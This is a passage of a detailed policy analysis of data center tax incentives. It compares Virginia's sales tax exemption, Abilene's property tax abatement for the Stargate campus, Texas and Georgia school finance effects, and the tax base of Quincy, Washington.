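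JLARC's November 2026 update is much less favorable. The state now gets back 22 cents for each dollar of tax it gives up, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Activity attracted by the exemption brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, $632.1 million less than companies saved. Estimated jobs per $1 million fell from 84 to 29, and the estimated boost to the state economy is now $6 million.

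It is hard to tell how much of this decline is real. Equipment's share of investment was still 68% in fiscal 2025, so a shift in spending from buildings to servers doesn't seem to explain it. Revenue fell by 54%, jobs by 65% and economic output by about 40%, whereas a lower estimate of how much investment the exemption attracts would have reduced all three by the same percentage. Changes to the model probably account for part of the decline, since IMPLAN regrouped its industries in 2025 and the state's analysts had to adjust their calculations.

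### How a county gains while the state loses

JLARC's figures of 22 and 48 cents leave out local taxes, the main public benefit of a data center, but the tax department's report includes them. Using a model from the state's business recruitment agency, the report estimates that companies' investments in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years. The companies saved $3.2 billion in sales tax on those investments, so state and local governments together would collect about $1.65 for each dollar waived.

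The state and the localities share the waived tax very unequally. The report doesn't give the split, but it can be estimated from the 6% rate.

| | Sales tax waived | Other taxes collected over five years | Collected per $1 waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | about $2.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 74 cents |
| Local and regional governments | about $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.96 |

(The state's 74 cents is higher than either of JLARC's figures partly because the agency's model credits the exemption with keeping jobs that already existed.)

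The state must make up the loss through other taxes or lower spending, so the cost falls on residents statewide. JLARC's gap of $632.1 million a year is about $72 for each of Virginia's 8.8 million people. The local revenue is far more concentrated, because 80% of the industry is in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties. JLARC found that many distressed counties, particularly in the southwest, lack the high-voltage lines and large, flat sites that data centers need. Families there help pay for the exemption but get no property tax relief from it.

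Georgia's exemption divides the gains similarly. The average project in a state evaluation is worth close to $2.3 billion and yields nearly $28 million a year in property tax, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

### How much would have come anyway

All these figures count every dollar of waived tax as a cost. The industry's best reply is that Virginia would never have collected much of this money, because many data centers would not have come without the exemption. As with a local abatement, the state loses only the tax on data centers that would have come anyway.

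In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have happened in Virginia without it, and it has since assumed a figure as high as 100%. Companies regularly rank sales tax exemptions among their main reasons for choosing a site. Their representatives told JLARC unanimously that letting Virginia's expire would make it harder to attract data centers and keep existing ones, though they have a financial interest in saying so. The evidence from other states is more persuasive. Every state that borders Virginia has an exemption, and the California and northern New Jersey markets, which have none, are small for their locations, although both also have expensive land and power. JLARC says nobody can determine precisely how much the exemption matters.

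Research on other incentives points to a much lower share. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. JLARC accepts this kind of evidence for other programs. Its *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) assumes that most of the jobs and investment from completed projects that had received grants would have come anyway.

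The Brookings researchers found that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale facilities, which cloud and AI companies build for their own computing, and 62% in colocation counties. Brookings concludes that power, land and fiber-optic connections decide where hyperscale facilities go. Incentives may therefore matter more for colocation facilities, although these produce the smallest employment gains.

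The 2% probably understates the saving in Virginia. In fiscal 2025, the exemption was worth 4% of the investment companies reported in the state, and about 15% of what they spent on buildings and site work. Even a saving of 2% could decide between two sites that are otherwise equally good, and data centers can choose among far more places than a hospital can. The true share is probably above Bartik's range and below 90%.

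This table shows the effect on the state budget under each assumption. The middle columns start from JLARC's 2024 estimate of 48 cents, and the last column starts from the 22 cents in the 2026 update.

| Share of investment the exemption attracts | Tax the state really loses per $1 waived | State revenue gained | Net result, 2024 estimate | Net result, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (JLARC) | 10 cents | 48 cents | gain of 38 cents | gain of 12 cents |
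| 50% | 50 cents | 27 cents | loss of 23 cents | loss of 38 cents |
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | 75 cents | 13 cents | loss of 62 cents | loss of 69 cents |

This calculation assumes that JLARC used the 90% share in both estimates. Using 100% for the 2024 estimate would change the results by only a few cents. But if JLARC used a much lower share in 2026, the figures in the last column are too pessimistic.

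Under JLARC's assumption, the exemption makes money for the state, even though it returns only 48 or 22 cents per dollar. The state breaks even if the exemption attracts about 65% of the investment on the 2024 figures, or about 80% on the 2026 figures. With the tax department's estimates, the same method gives a break-even point of about 57% for the state and only 20% for local governments. If the share is between 20% and 57%, local governments gain money while the state loses it.

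The tax department's report makes a similar comparison but understates the case for the exemption. It says that state and local governments would lose nearly $1.3 billion over five years without the exemption, but it gets that number by subtracting the waived sales tax from revenue that never included it. Governments collect $5.3 billion with the exemption and would collect $858 million without it if 90% of the investment went elsewhere, a loss of about $4.5 billion.

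The case for exempting replacement servers is weaker than the case for exempting the first purchase. A company choosing a site can easily go to another state, but one that has already put up the building has a strong reason to stay. The recruitment agency's model assumes that existing jobs are at some risk when equipment wears out, though the agency acknowledges among the model's limitations that construction costs encourage companies to keep using their buildings. JLARC suggested a compromise along these lines, in which the full exemption would end in 2035 and a partial one would continue until 2050. But companies look 15 to 20 years ahead when they compare sites, so cutting later savings could still deter some of them.

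Exemptions must attract a far smaller share of investment for the country as a whole than for any one state. If Virginia alone dropped its exemption, some data centers would go to its neighbors. If every state dropped its exemption, companies would still need data centers, and most would presumably build them in the United States and pay the tax. Each state can therefore have a good reason to keep its exemption even though the states together lose revenue.

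### The argument that it isn't a subsidy

Some of the exemption's defenders don't count it as revenue that Virginia gives up. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) agrees with the Cato Institute that exempting business equipment is sound tax policy, and adds that states almost always do it.

Virginia's exemption doesn't follow that principle closely. A dental practice that buys a server for its office can't meet the $150 million investment requirement, so it pays the tax that Amazon avoids. A state aiming for neutral taxation would also have no reason to require 50 well-paid jobs. Those conditions make sense only if the state is buying something with the exemption, and then it is fair to ask what it got for the money. Whatever the exemption is called, the state has to make up for the missing revenue.

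### Other states, and Virginia's tax on electricity

JLARC counted 34 states with a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2024, plus four with no sales tax. More recent counts of 38 to 40 generally include other kinds of tax break. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least 10 states were losing more than $100 million a year. Texas alone gives up more than $1 billion a year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*).

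Several states have started to pull back:

- Washington's legislature narrowed its exemption for urban counties in 2026 so that it covers only new construction, according to Washington's legislative auditor, who had found that nobody had built a new data center with it. The state has also ended its tax break on replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to abolish what remains, according to Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, but he needs the legislature's approval.
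- Arizona's 2026 budget freezes its exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reported.
- Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on exemptions, according to the National Taxpayers Union.
- Minnesota acted a year earlier, and only on electricity. It repealed the sales tax exemption for the power that data centers use in 2025, according to the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office's *Data Center Equipment Eval Summary* (2026).

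Virginia came close to a government shutdown over its exemption. State senators, led by finance committee chair L. Louise Lucas, wanted data centers to "pay their fair share", and the legislature's regular session ended without a budget. In June 2026, Democratic leaders of the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption and put a temporary tax on data centers' electricity, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Taylor (2026) reported in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that the tax is the first statewide one in the country aimed specifically at data centers' power use.

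The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, capped at a total of $600 million a year, and the state refunds anything it collects above the cap, according to News From The States. JLARC's 2024 report put the industry's demand at about 5,050 megawatts. At that level all year, data centers would owe about $490 million. They would reach the cap at an average of roughly 6,200 megawatts, and given how fast the industry is growing, they may already have reached it. Growth beyond that point adds no revenue from this tax, while the industry's sales tax savings keep rising.

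Still, $600 million equals about 43 cents for every dollar of the state's own share of the exemption in fiscal 2025. Added to JLARC's 22 cents, it would bring the state's return to about 65 cents, and it doesn't reduce the revenue counties collect. The legislature has yet to decide what happens after the two-year budget ends. A joint subcommittee is reviewing the exemption and must make recommendations by December 15, 2026, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*.

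## Abilene, Texas: most of the property tax excused

Abilene, a West Texas city of about 126,000 people, agreed to excuse most of its property tax on a single data center campus with a planned cost of more than $47 billion. Loudoun County, by contrast, cut its tax rate with revenue from data centers that pay its taxes in full. The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land. The developer Crusoe leases part of it and is constructing the buildings for Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. The city expects a lot of money even with the tax break, but most of it is still a forecast.

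### What the city and county agreed to

Texas cities and counties can designate "reinvestment zones" and excuse owners there from part of their property tax for up to ten years. The Texas Comptroller's guidance on abatements describes the process. Abilene and Taylor County made tax abatement agreements for Lancium's campus in 2021, their first in over a decade. They amended the agreements in June 2024, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024), the city's business recruitment agency. They amended them again in 2025 as the project grew.

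The city and the county reportedly both give an 85% discount on property tax for ten years. That figure deserves some caution because it appears on Urban Renewal Atlas, a website with no named author. The site applies the discount to an investment of $3.5 billion, roughly the amount for the first two buildings, so the later six may have different terms. The ten-year term does match the legal maximum.

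The development corporation described the deal in its application for a statewide award, the Texas Economic Development Council's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). It recommended the arrangement as a model for other towns, citing abatements that take effect in phases as the companies reach investment milestones and a standing process for renegotiating when a project expands. It expected at least 50 permanent jobs in each building.

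The promised investment has grown much faster than the promised jobs. The first figures below come from the Development Corporation of Abilene (2021), the second from the Texas Economic Development Council (2024), and the last from the Development Corporation's *Project Radiance* (2025), which summarizes the eight-building plan.

| Announced | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
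| December 2021 | $2.4 billion over 20 years | 57 | $42 million |
| November 2024 | $3.4 billion | 100 | $34 million |
| May 2025 | $47 billion | 400 | $118 million |

Expected jobs are also less certain than guaranteed ones. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, examined 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers across Texas. The agreements guaranteed 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center, and roughly half had no job requirement. If Abilene's agreements are among the 53, either they account for most of the 465 guaranteed jobs or many of the 400 jobs expected in Abilene are not guaranteed. Companies can hire more people than a contract requires, but a local government that gives up tax in exchange for jobs usually wants some way to get the money back if the jobs don't appear.

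### Jobs and housing so far

Abilene has had a construction boom. More than 3,000 workers were on the site every day by the summer of 2025, and the development corporation expected nearly 5,000 as work continued. If the site averaged 4,000 workers for two years, that would be 8,000 job-years, as many as the 400 permanent jobs would provide in 20 years.

The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a ninth building, estimated to cost $6.3 billion, with construction scheduled from February 2026 to April 2027. That estimate covers only the "core and shell". At the same cost per square foot, the first eight buildings would cost about $34 billion, so the advertised $47 billion may leave out many of the servers.

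The permanent workforce is much smaller. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers*, a fact sheet for towns considering a project, cites a 2025 report that the Abilene data center would have only 100 employees when it opened. Even the full 400 would equal about 0.3% of the 140,000 people in the area from which the city's employers draw workers. They may be good jobs, and the development corporation says they will include both entry-level and engineering positions, but 400 jobs are too few to transform a local economy of that size.

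The development corporation also publicized an estimate by the economist Ray Perryman that the finished campus will add $330.6 million a year to local gross product. That is more than $800,000 per permanent job, far more than any plausible wage. Some of that output comes from other businesses, and much of the rest is probably the return on buildings and equipment, which goes to owners who mostly live elsewhere.

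Several thousand construction workers also need somewhere to live. Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, reported in August that the project had set off a housing crisis in Abilene and that some residents were wondering when the benefits would come. Landlords and hotels gain from the extra demand, and the city collects sales tax on what the workers buy. Tenants who don't work on the site face more competition for housing and don't directly receive any property tax cut. The pressure should ease when the builders leave, though a ninth building delays their departure.

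### What the city and county should receive

The development corporation estimates that the eight buildings will bring the city $22.6 million and Taylor County $18 million a year in property tax for 20 years. Those sums equal 32% of the city's property tax budget for fiscal 2025 and 25% of the county's. If both governments held their total levies steady and used all of this money to lower other owners' bills, a homeowner who pays $1,000 in tax to each would save $570 a year. That is far more than the average homeowner in Loudoun or Prince William has saved.

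Taylor County Judge Phil Crowley, who heads the county government, said the county's share of the revenue would support emergency services, infrastructure and existing programs, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). He didn't mention lower taxes. Spending the money this way may be sensible, especially in a county that has to serve thousands of temporary residents, but it wouldn't reduce homeowners' tax bills.

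How much tax the city and county are giving up depends on how the development corporation reached its forecast. An abatement can't last longer than ten years, so there are two possible explanations for a forecast of steady payments over 20 years. The $40.6 million could be an average of ten low years under the abatement and ten high years after it. Or the buildings and equipment could lose so much value in the first decade that the full tax on them afterward is no more than 15% of what it would have been at the start. The table shows both cases and assumes that the 85% discount covers all eight buildings.

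| City and county combined | Average of ten low and ten high years | Same payment every year |
|---|---|---|
| Received per year during the abatement | $10.6 million | $40.6 million |
| Due per year with no abatement | $70.6 million | $270.7 million |
| Excused per year | $60 million | $230.1 million |
| Excused over ten years | $600 million | $2.3 billion |
| Excused per permanent job | $1.5 million | $5.8 million |

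In the first version, the city would receive $5.9 million a year during the abatement instead of $39.3 million, and the county $4.7 million instead of $31.3 million. In the second, the city would receive $22.6 million a year instead of $150.7 million, and the county $18 million instead of $120 million. The first version assumes that the property's value stays constant. If the property is worth more in the early years, which seems likely, the city and county are excusing more than $600 million.

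Residents' potential savings depend heavily on the timing. In the first version, the homeowner who pays $1,000 to each government could save only about $150 a year until the abatement ends, even if officials passed on every dollar.

Early payments may be smaller still. According to Que Onda Magazine's *Oracle Seeks Lower Tax Bill on Massive Texas Data Center*, an uncorroborated report, the county appraisal district valued the first phase at $200 million, and Oracle protested that this was too high. An 85% abatement would leave $30 million of that taxable, which yields $300,000 a year for every $1.00 of tax per $100 of taxable value. The appraisers were presumably valuing an unfinished site, so the figure is a poor guide to later years. But it shows that a project's taxable value can be far below its advertised cost, and that a company with an abatement can still contest the rest of its bill.

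### Whether Abilene needed to offer the abatement

The development corporation's award application called the abatements one of the key components in securing the expansion. The corporation had an incentive to credit them, but it could be right. Texas has plenty of other flat land where the company could build, and a tax difference of hundreds of millions of dollars would matter to a company planning to spend $47 billion.

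The odds can be worked out roughly from the version with low and high years. Over 20 years, Abilene and Taylor County would collect 57.5% of the full tax. The abatement therefore pays off if the chance that the companies would have built there anyway was below 57.5%, and loses money if it was higher. (This ignores the cost of serving the campus and the fact that money now is worth more than money later. The delay makes the deal look worse, because the full payments come in the second decade.)

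The abatement was probably more important in 2021 than in 2025. In 2021, Lancium was still choosing a town for its second campus. By the time the city and county approved the six extra buildings, Lancium had finished a 200-megawatt substation in Abilene and was building a one-gigawatt substation, and Crusoe was already at work. AI companies were short of power and in a hurry, so the site would have been hard to give up over local taxes, although the companies could still have put later buildings elsewhere.

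Some developers do without a tax abatement. CyrusOne, a data center company, withdrew its request for one in Freestone County, in East Texas, though the Freestone County Times (2026) cautioned that this didn't mean the project was off. If CyrusOne goes ahead, the county will collect the full tax, when it might have accepted much less.

### Why a school district keeps only part of the money

The 85% discount applies only to city and county taxes. Texas school districts can't abate their taxes, as Compute Law Blog explains, and school taxes are the biggest part of a typical property tax bill. The state used to let districts limit the taxable value of large projects, but that program expired at the end of 2022. The blog says its replacement, JETI, doesn't cover data centers, although the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) lists JETI among the tax breaks it wants to deny them. If school taxes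 are half of the total, a company with an 85% abatement from its city and county still pays 57.5% of what it would owe without the abatement.

Abilene's schools should therefore receive the same tax from the campus with or without the abatement, if the companies would have come either way. Texas school districts levy two taxes, and the state treats them very differently, which affects how much of the money the schools can keep.

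The larger one pays for operations, mostly salaries. A state formula sets how much operating money each district is entitled to, based mainly on how many students it has and what they need. The district's own tax counts toward that amount first, and the state pays the rest. When a data center adds $10 million to the basic operating tax, the state cuts its aid by about $10 million, and the schools have roughly what they had before. A district whose tax brings in more than its entitlement has to hand over most of the surplus, a rule called recapture, or "Robin Hood". (The district can add a few cents to its basic rate, and it may keep more of what those raise.)

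The smaller tax repays the debt on school buildings, and nearly all of that benefit stays local. A district with $5 billion of taxable property and bond payments of $15 million a year needs a debt rate of 30 cents per $100. If a data center adds another $5 billion, the rate can fall to 15 cents. Texas exempts the first $140,000 of a home's value from school taxes, so the owner of a $300,000 house would save $240 a year. Homeowners may also pay a lower operating rate, because the state reduces a district's basic rate when property values there grow quickly. This saving is limited, because the state won't let that rate fall below 90% of the highest in Texas.

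John Kuhn, the superintendent of Abilene's school district, called the projects "a game-changer" in the award application. He said they could reduce average school taxes and also let the district borrow for modern buildings. The district can do some of each, but it can't use the same dollar of new tax revenue for both. In the example, a district that doubled its debt payments to $30 million would have better schools but the same 30-cent rate.

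Borrowing against servers is risky because a school bond can run for decades, while servers last about five years. If the tax base in the example dropped from $10 billion to $7 billion, the district would need a rate of 43 cents per $100 of taxable value to make the same $30 million payment, and the homeowner's debt tax would rise from $480 to $686.

These rules also make other states' results a weaker guide for Texas towns. Former senator Alan Armstrong says that Pryor, Oklahoma, where Google has run data centers for years, has some of the best-funded schools in its area. A Texas district could use a data center's taxes to pay for better buildings, but the state would take back most of the extra operating money.

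### The $5.1 billion forecast

Texas as a whole could collect far more than Abilene's figures suggest. Cobler reported in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (December 1, 2026) a forecast that data centers will pay $5.1 billion a year in local property tax by 2028, while keeping billions more through tax breaks. Economists told him the money could fund more social services or reduce property tax bills.

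TXP, an economic analysis firm, made the forecast for Texans for Economic Liberty, a business group that promotes digital infrastructure. TXP built the estimate in stages, according to *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028* (Trapnell, 2026).

| Which data centers | Added revenue per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Operating now (2027 taxes) | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
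| Under construction, once fully online | $2.8 billion | $5.1 billion |
| One sixth of those in planning | $5.2 billion | $10.3 billion |

The first row is the most reliable because those buildings exist, although appraisers can still change their values and owners can still protest. The second depends on companies finishing everything now under construction and filling it with equipment in time for the 2028 tax bills. Texas assesses property as of January 1, so servers that arrive in the spring of 2028 won't count until 2029. The last row is closer to speculation. TXP sensibly assumed that most of the planned projects will never open, but there is no obvious reason to choose one sixth over one tenth. If all the planned projects opened, they would yield about $31 billion a year.

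If local governments passed on all of the $5.1 billion, it would average about $160 a year per Texan. That is a real benefit, but most people wouldn't call it "far lower taxes", and the amount would differ greatly between places.

TXP expects about three quarters of the 2027 revenue to go to school districts. Schools normally collect around half of Texas property tax, and their share here is probably higher because cities and counties have abated so much of theirs. Under the school finance rules, much of this money will reduce what the state spends on education. Whether the state uses the savings for tax cuts or something else, the benefit will be spread across Texas, and the host town will get only a small part of it.

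In August, Denton, north of Dallas, proposed a $2.22 billion budget that would cut its property tax rate and raise employees' pay, partly with data center revenue. Officials were already warning that the extra revenue might not last (McPhate, 2026, *Denton starts planning out $2.22B budget*). Loudoun has had the same problem with revenue from taxes on business equipment, which can shrink within a few years.

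### What the state gives up

Texas also exempts data centers from state sales tax. When legislators created the exemption 13 years ago, they expected it to cost at most $14 million over a two-year budget, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (Gainey, 2026). Cobler and Mahajan reported that it cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022, then more than $150 million in 2023. By 2025 it cost $1.1 billion, and the state comptroller expects it to cost $3.2 billion over two years. Three years ago, the comptroller's office projected about $180 million for the 2027-2028 budget.

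The school finance formula lets the state recover some of this. If 70% of the school revenue in TXP's forecast is operating tax that replaces state aid, the state would save about $1.2 billion in 2027, or roughly three quarters of the exemption's annual cost. In 2028 it would save about $2.7 billion, more than the exemption's cost, which the state projects at just over $1.5 billion a year. This is a better argument for the exemption than the industry's usual one about jobs, because the saving appears directly in the state budget.

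But the two forecasts don't fit together well. Raising another $2.8 billion in property tax would take about $140 billion of new taxable property if owners pay an average of 2% of its value. In Virginia, 68% of data center investment goes into equipment. The same share in Texas would mean about $95 billion of servers and other equipment, and exempting all of it from the 6.25% state sales tax would cost nearly $6 billion. So if TXP is right about how much property is coming, the comptroller's estimate of the exemption's cost is probably far too low. Public Citizen similarly notes that the comptroller's long-range figures date from January 2025 and so miss much of the recent growth.

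As in Virginia, the two sides disagree about how much investment would have come without tax breaks. The industry calls them crucial to its investment in Texas, while critics credit cheap land and electricity, according to Cobler and Mahajan.

Legislators of both parties have become skeptical. State Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the finance committee, called the new numbers "unsustainable" and said she was considering a bill to repeal the exemption when the legislature meets in January 2027. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that several senators supported repeal at a July hearing, and that some discussed whether Texas should keep honoring exemptions it has already granted, which the firm considers a serious risk for the industry. Every Texan (2026), a policy group that testified to the senators, called the tax breaks outdated but accepted that data centers can enlarge a community's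 tax base. Repealing the state exemption would leave that tax base in place, unless companies chose to build elsewhere.

### Georgia's schools

Georgia schools lose money mainly through sales tax exemptions for data centers. In October 2026 the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First estimated that these exemptions would cost the state's school districts roughly $300 million this year. *Georgia's data center building boom comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026) reported some of the district estimates, including $35.5 million for Gwinnett County, the largest in Georgia, and $3.6 million for Newton County. Good Jobs First also put the loss of local sales taxes, including those that pay for school construction, at as much as $645 million. It considers its totals an undercount because they omit property tax abatements, which local development authorities sometimes also negotiate.

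The group's report cites University of Georgia research finding that about 70% of the construction would have happened anyway. On that basis, the schools lose about $210 million of the $300 million, and the other 30% of the projects bring in property tax that districts wouldn't otherwise have.

Not all school officials see a problem. Cobb County's district stands to lose about $18 million by the group's estimate, but a spokesperson said, "We have not seen impacts on our schools from data centers." That is understandable, since a district rarely notices revenue it never received. Some technology companies say they look for ways to support students. This help can be generous, but Oklahoma State University Extension advises towns to treat voluntary contributions as a supplement, because they usually aren't in the contract and a company can stop them.

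## Quincy, Washington: a small town with a large data center tax base

Most of Abilene's data center money is still a forecast, but Quincy, a farming town of about 8,500 people in central Washington, has been taxing data centers for nearly two decades. Washington gives them no property tax break. Loudoun collects far more, but it is a wealthy suburb, and Gavin Baker uses Quincy to argue that the AI boom can rescue struggling towns. Quincy has benefited from data centers, though the gains are clearer in its public buildings than in its homeowners' total tax bills.

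### What drew the companies

Microsoft, Yahoo, Intuit and Ask.com had located data centers in Grant County, which includes Quincy, by 2007, according to *Data Center Equipment* (2017), a report by Washington's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee. The county's public utility runs two dams on the Columbia River. Land was cheap, and the utility had already laid fiber-optic lines, as the news service The Center Square noted. During construction of the first three data centers, Quincy's sales tax revenue rose from about $800,000 in 2006 to more than $4 million in both 2007 and 2008, according to The Daily Herald's *Data fuels Quincy's boom*.

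Cheap power was probably Quincy's biggest attraction. In 2015 the real estate firm CBRE compared data center costs in 30 markets, assuming computer hardware cost the same everywhere. Hardware made up 36% of project costs in the average market and 41% in Quincy, which implies a project in Quincy cost about 12% less than average. Cheaper electricity accounts for more than half of that difference. Sales tax on the hardware would have been about 3% of the average project's cost, or less than half the saving on power.

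Taxes still mattered to the companies. The first ones arrived before Washington had a data center exemption, but some had hoped to use an older tax break for manufacturers. When the state's attorney general concluded in December 2007 that data centers didn't qualify, Microsoft and Yahoo stopped construction. In 2009 Microsoft said it was moving servers out of the state because of local tax laws, and a year later the legislature exempted rural data centers from sales tax. When the exemption briefly lapsed in 2011 and 2012, several companies instead built or expanded in Oregon, which has no sales tax, according to a 2024 investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times. This suggests that the exemption influenced some decisions, although the cheap power would surely have brought some data centers to Quincy anyway.

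### How much of the tax base they make up

The usually cited figure for data centers' share of Quincy's property tax base is 57%. It comes from Alex Ybarra, the state representative from Quincy, rather than the county assessor. He gave it in an interview with Rendorio (2026) for *Washington lawmakers push to regulate data centers*. Ybarra is also the source of a different figure, 75%, which Federal Way Mirror's *Are data centers good or bad?* (2026) took from an NPR report.

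The 57% may refer to the school district, which presumably includes farmland outside the town, and the 75% to the town itself. Ybarra also said that data centers pay $25 million of a $44 million school levy, which is also 57%. Since all owners in a district pay the same rate, data centers' share of the levy equals their share of the district's tax base. His figure of $6.1 billion for Quincy's total property value looks less reliable, because the Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025) gives almost the same number, $6.14 billion, for the ten largest taxpayers in the whole county.

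Official figures make it very likely that data centers account for most of Quincy's property value. The town's property was worth $217 million in 1998 and $2.7 billion about 20 years later, according to city documents that The Daily Herald obtained. Even if the older property had quadrupled in value, it would have made up less than a third of the new total. Some of the rest was new houses and food plants, but the county assessor, Melissa McKnight, told the Columbia Basin Herald that most of the growth in the county's tax base was due to data centers. By 2025, six of the county's ten largest taxpayers were data centers in Quincy.

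### How Washington's levy limit treats new value

In Washington, a local government can raise its regular levy by only 1% a year, plus an allowance for new construction. The allowance equals the value of the new construction multiplied by the previous year's tax rate. New buildings therefore give a town more revenue without lowering anyone's tax rate.

Servers, by contrast, add to the tax base but not to the allowance, because a Washington State Legislature rule limits "new construction" to real property, which excludes equipment. The levy statute, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 84.55.010*, makes an exception for wind, solar and geothermal equipment but doesn't list servers. When a company installs servers, the town has to spread nearly the same levy over more property, so its tax rate falls automatically.

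The table shows the effect on a hypothetical town with a levy of $1 million and a tax base of $500 million. A company builds a data center there with a $100 million building and $900 million of equipment.

| Case | Levy | Tax base | Rate per $100 | Town tax on a $300,000 home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.00 million | $500 million | 20.0 cents | $600 |
| Only the building adds to the levy (Washington's rule) | $1.21 million | $1.5 billion | 8.1 cents | $242 |
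| Equipment adds to the levy too | $3.01 million | $1.5 billion | 20.1 cents | $602 |
| Washington's rule, a year later, with equipment at half its value | $1.22 million | $1.05 billion | 11.6 cents | $349 |

Most of the value in Quincy's data centers is in the equipment. McKnight described the buildings as little more than fancy warehouses. The state's rule has therefore directed much of the benefit toward lower tax rates, whereas Loudoun's supervisors could choose each year between cutting taxes and spending more.

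As the last row shows, the risk is that other owners have to make up the difference when servers lose value. They would also pay slightly more if a data center owner won a dispute over its assessment. Sabey, a developer with several data centers in Quincy, sued the county over about $2 million in property taxes, arguing that its property there was worth only $123 million in 2021, according to KPQ's *Quincy Data Center Suing For $2 Million In Property Taxes*.

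The Washington Department of Revenue's *How the 1% property tax levy limit works* explains that school bonds and other voter-approved levies are mostly exempt from the limit. Residents decide how much to spend through these levies, and data centers pay most of the bill. If data centers own 57% of the property, a dollar for a new school costs everyone else 43 cents, which gives residents a strong reason to vote yes.

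### Tax rates and bills

Quincy's city tax rate fell from 31.2 cents per $100 in 2006, before the data centers, to 19.7 cents in 2016 and 8.8 cents in 2025, a 72% cut that is much deeper than Loudoun's. A home would have to be worth more than three and a half times its 2006 value for the owner to pay the city more today. Most homes probably haven't gained that much, so the typical homeowner very likely pays the city fewer dollars than in 2006.

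The city's yearly property tax revenue also rose, from $839,300 in 1998 to $4.29 million two decades later. At 1% a year it would have reached only about $1 million, so most of the increase must have come from new construction or from any increases that voters approved.

But the city's tax is a small part of the bill. The owner of a $300,000 home paid Quincy about $263 in 2025, and paid much more to the schools, the county, the hospital district and the state. The workgroup's figures for the county's ten largest taxpayers give a rough idea of the combined rate. They paid $4.2 million on $313 million of property in 2006, or $1.36 per $100, and $54.3 million on $6.14 billion in 2025, or 88 cents. (Some of these taxpayers are outside Quincy.)

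The combined rate therefore fell by about 35%, though part of that drop would have happened anyway because the 1% limit pushes rates down whenever property values rise quickly. A homeowner whose house has gained more than 53% in value since 2006 probably pays more in total than before. The statewide average was 90 cents in 2025, almost the same as Quincy's. Ownwell, a company that sells help with tax appeals, reports similarly close overall rates in *Quincy, Grant County, Washington Property Taxes*, with 0.91% of a home's value for the town and 0.92% for the state.

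Quincy's homeowners pay a roughly average tax rate and get far more for it than a farm town of 8,500 could normally afford. The town has a new $80 million high school, a city hall, a library, police and fire stations and a wastewater treatment plant. A new hospital was a $55 million project. About 80% of the streets now have sidewalks, up from 5%, and the city plans an indoor soccer center. The new fire station lowered insurance rates. Without the data centers, residents would have had to pay much higher taxes or forgo most of these improvements.

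East Wenatchee, which also has a cluster of data centers, offers some further support. The combined tax rate on one property the workgroup examined there fell about 20%, from 98 cents per $100 in 2023 to 78 cents in 2025. That is a large drop, although one property over two years is thin evidence.

### Whether Quincy became "successful and rich"

Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2012 to 13.1% in 2023, according to Microsoft. In a town of 8,500, that is about 1,400 fewer people in poverty. Data centers could have contributed a lot to this decline. The workgroup, whose members included Microsoft, Amazon and Sabey, counted about 900 direct jobs in Quincy, or more than one for every ten residents. By comparison, the 400 permanent jobs expected in Abilene equal about 0.3% of its area's population.

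The poverty figures can't show how much of the improvement data centers caused. Microsoft doesn't compare Quincy with similar farm towns, and its comparison starts soon after a severe recession. The national poverty rate also fell, by about a quarter, and Washington's minimum wage rose from about $9 to nearly $16 an hour, which would have helped farm and packing workers regardless. The job count doesn't show how many of the 900 workers live in Quincy or how many were poor before they were hired.

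The effects of farming and food processing are particularly hard to separate from those of data centers because all three support the same shops and services. Washington's JLARC used an economic model with a jobs multiplier of 4.5 for data processing and 4.2 for fruit and vegetable processing. A good year for french fry producers could therefore lift the local economy in much the same way as a new data center. Town statistics on income and poverty combine these effects.

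After more than 15 years of data centers, Grant County as a whole had not become rich and did not have "jobs all over the place." Its unemployment rate in 2023 was 5.9%, compared with 4.5% statewide, and it was still on the state's list of distressed areas. These figures are weak evidence about Quincy itself, since the county is much bigger than the town.

### What the rural exemption cost the state

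Quincy pays for little of the sales tax exemption that helped attract its data centers. The only published audit of the rural exemption, JLARC's 2017 report, compared the sales tax that companies avoided in fiscal 2016 with the property tax they paid on their data centers. JLARC calculated that the exemption would break even if it had attracted 72% of the investment. Splitting the audit's figures by level of government gives a very different break-even point for each level.

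| Fiscal 2016 | Sales tax waived | Property tax paid | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
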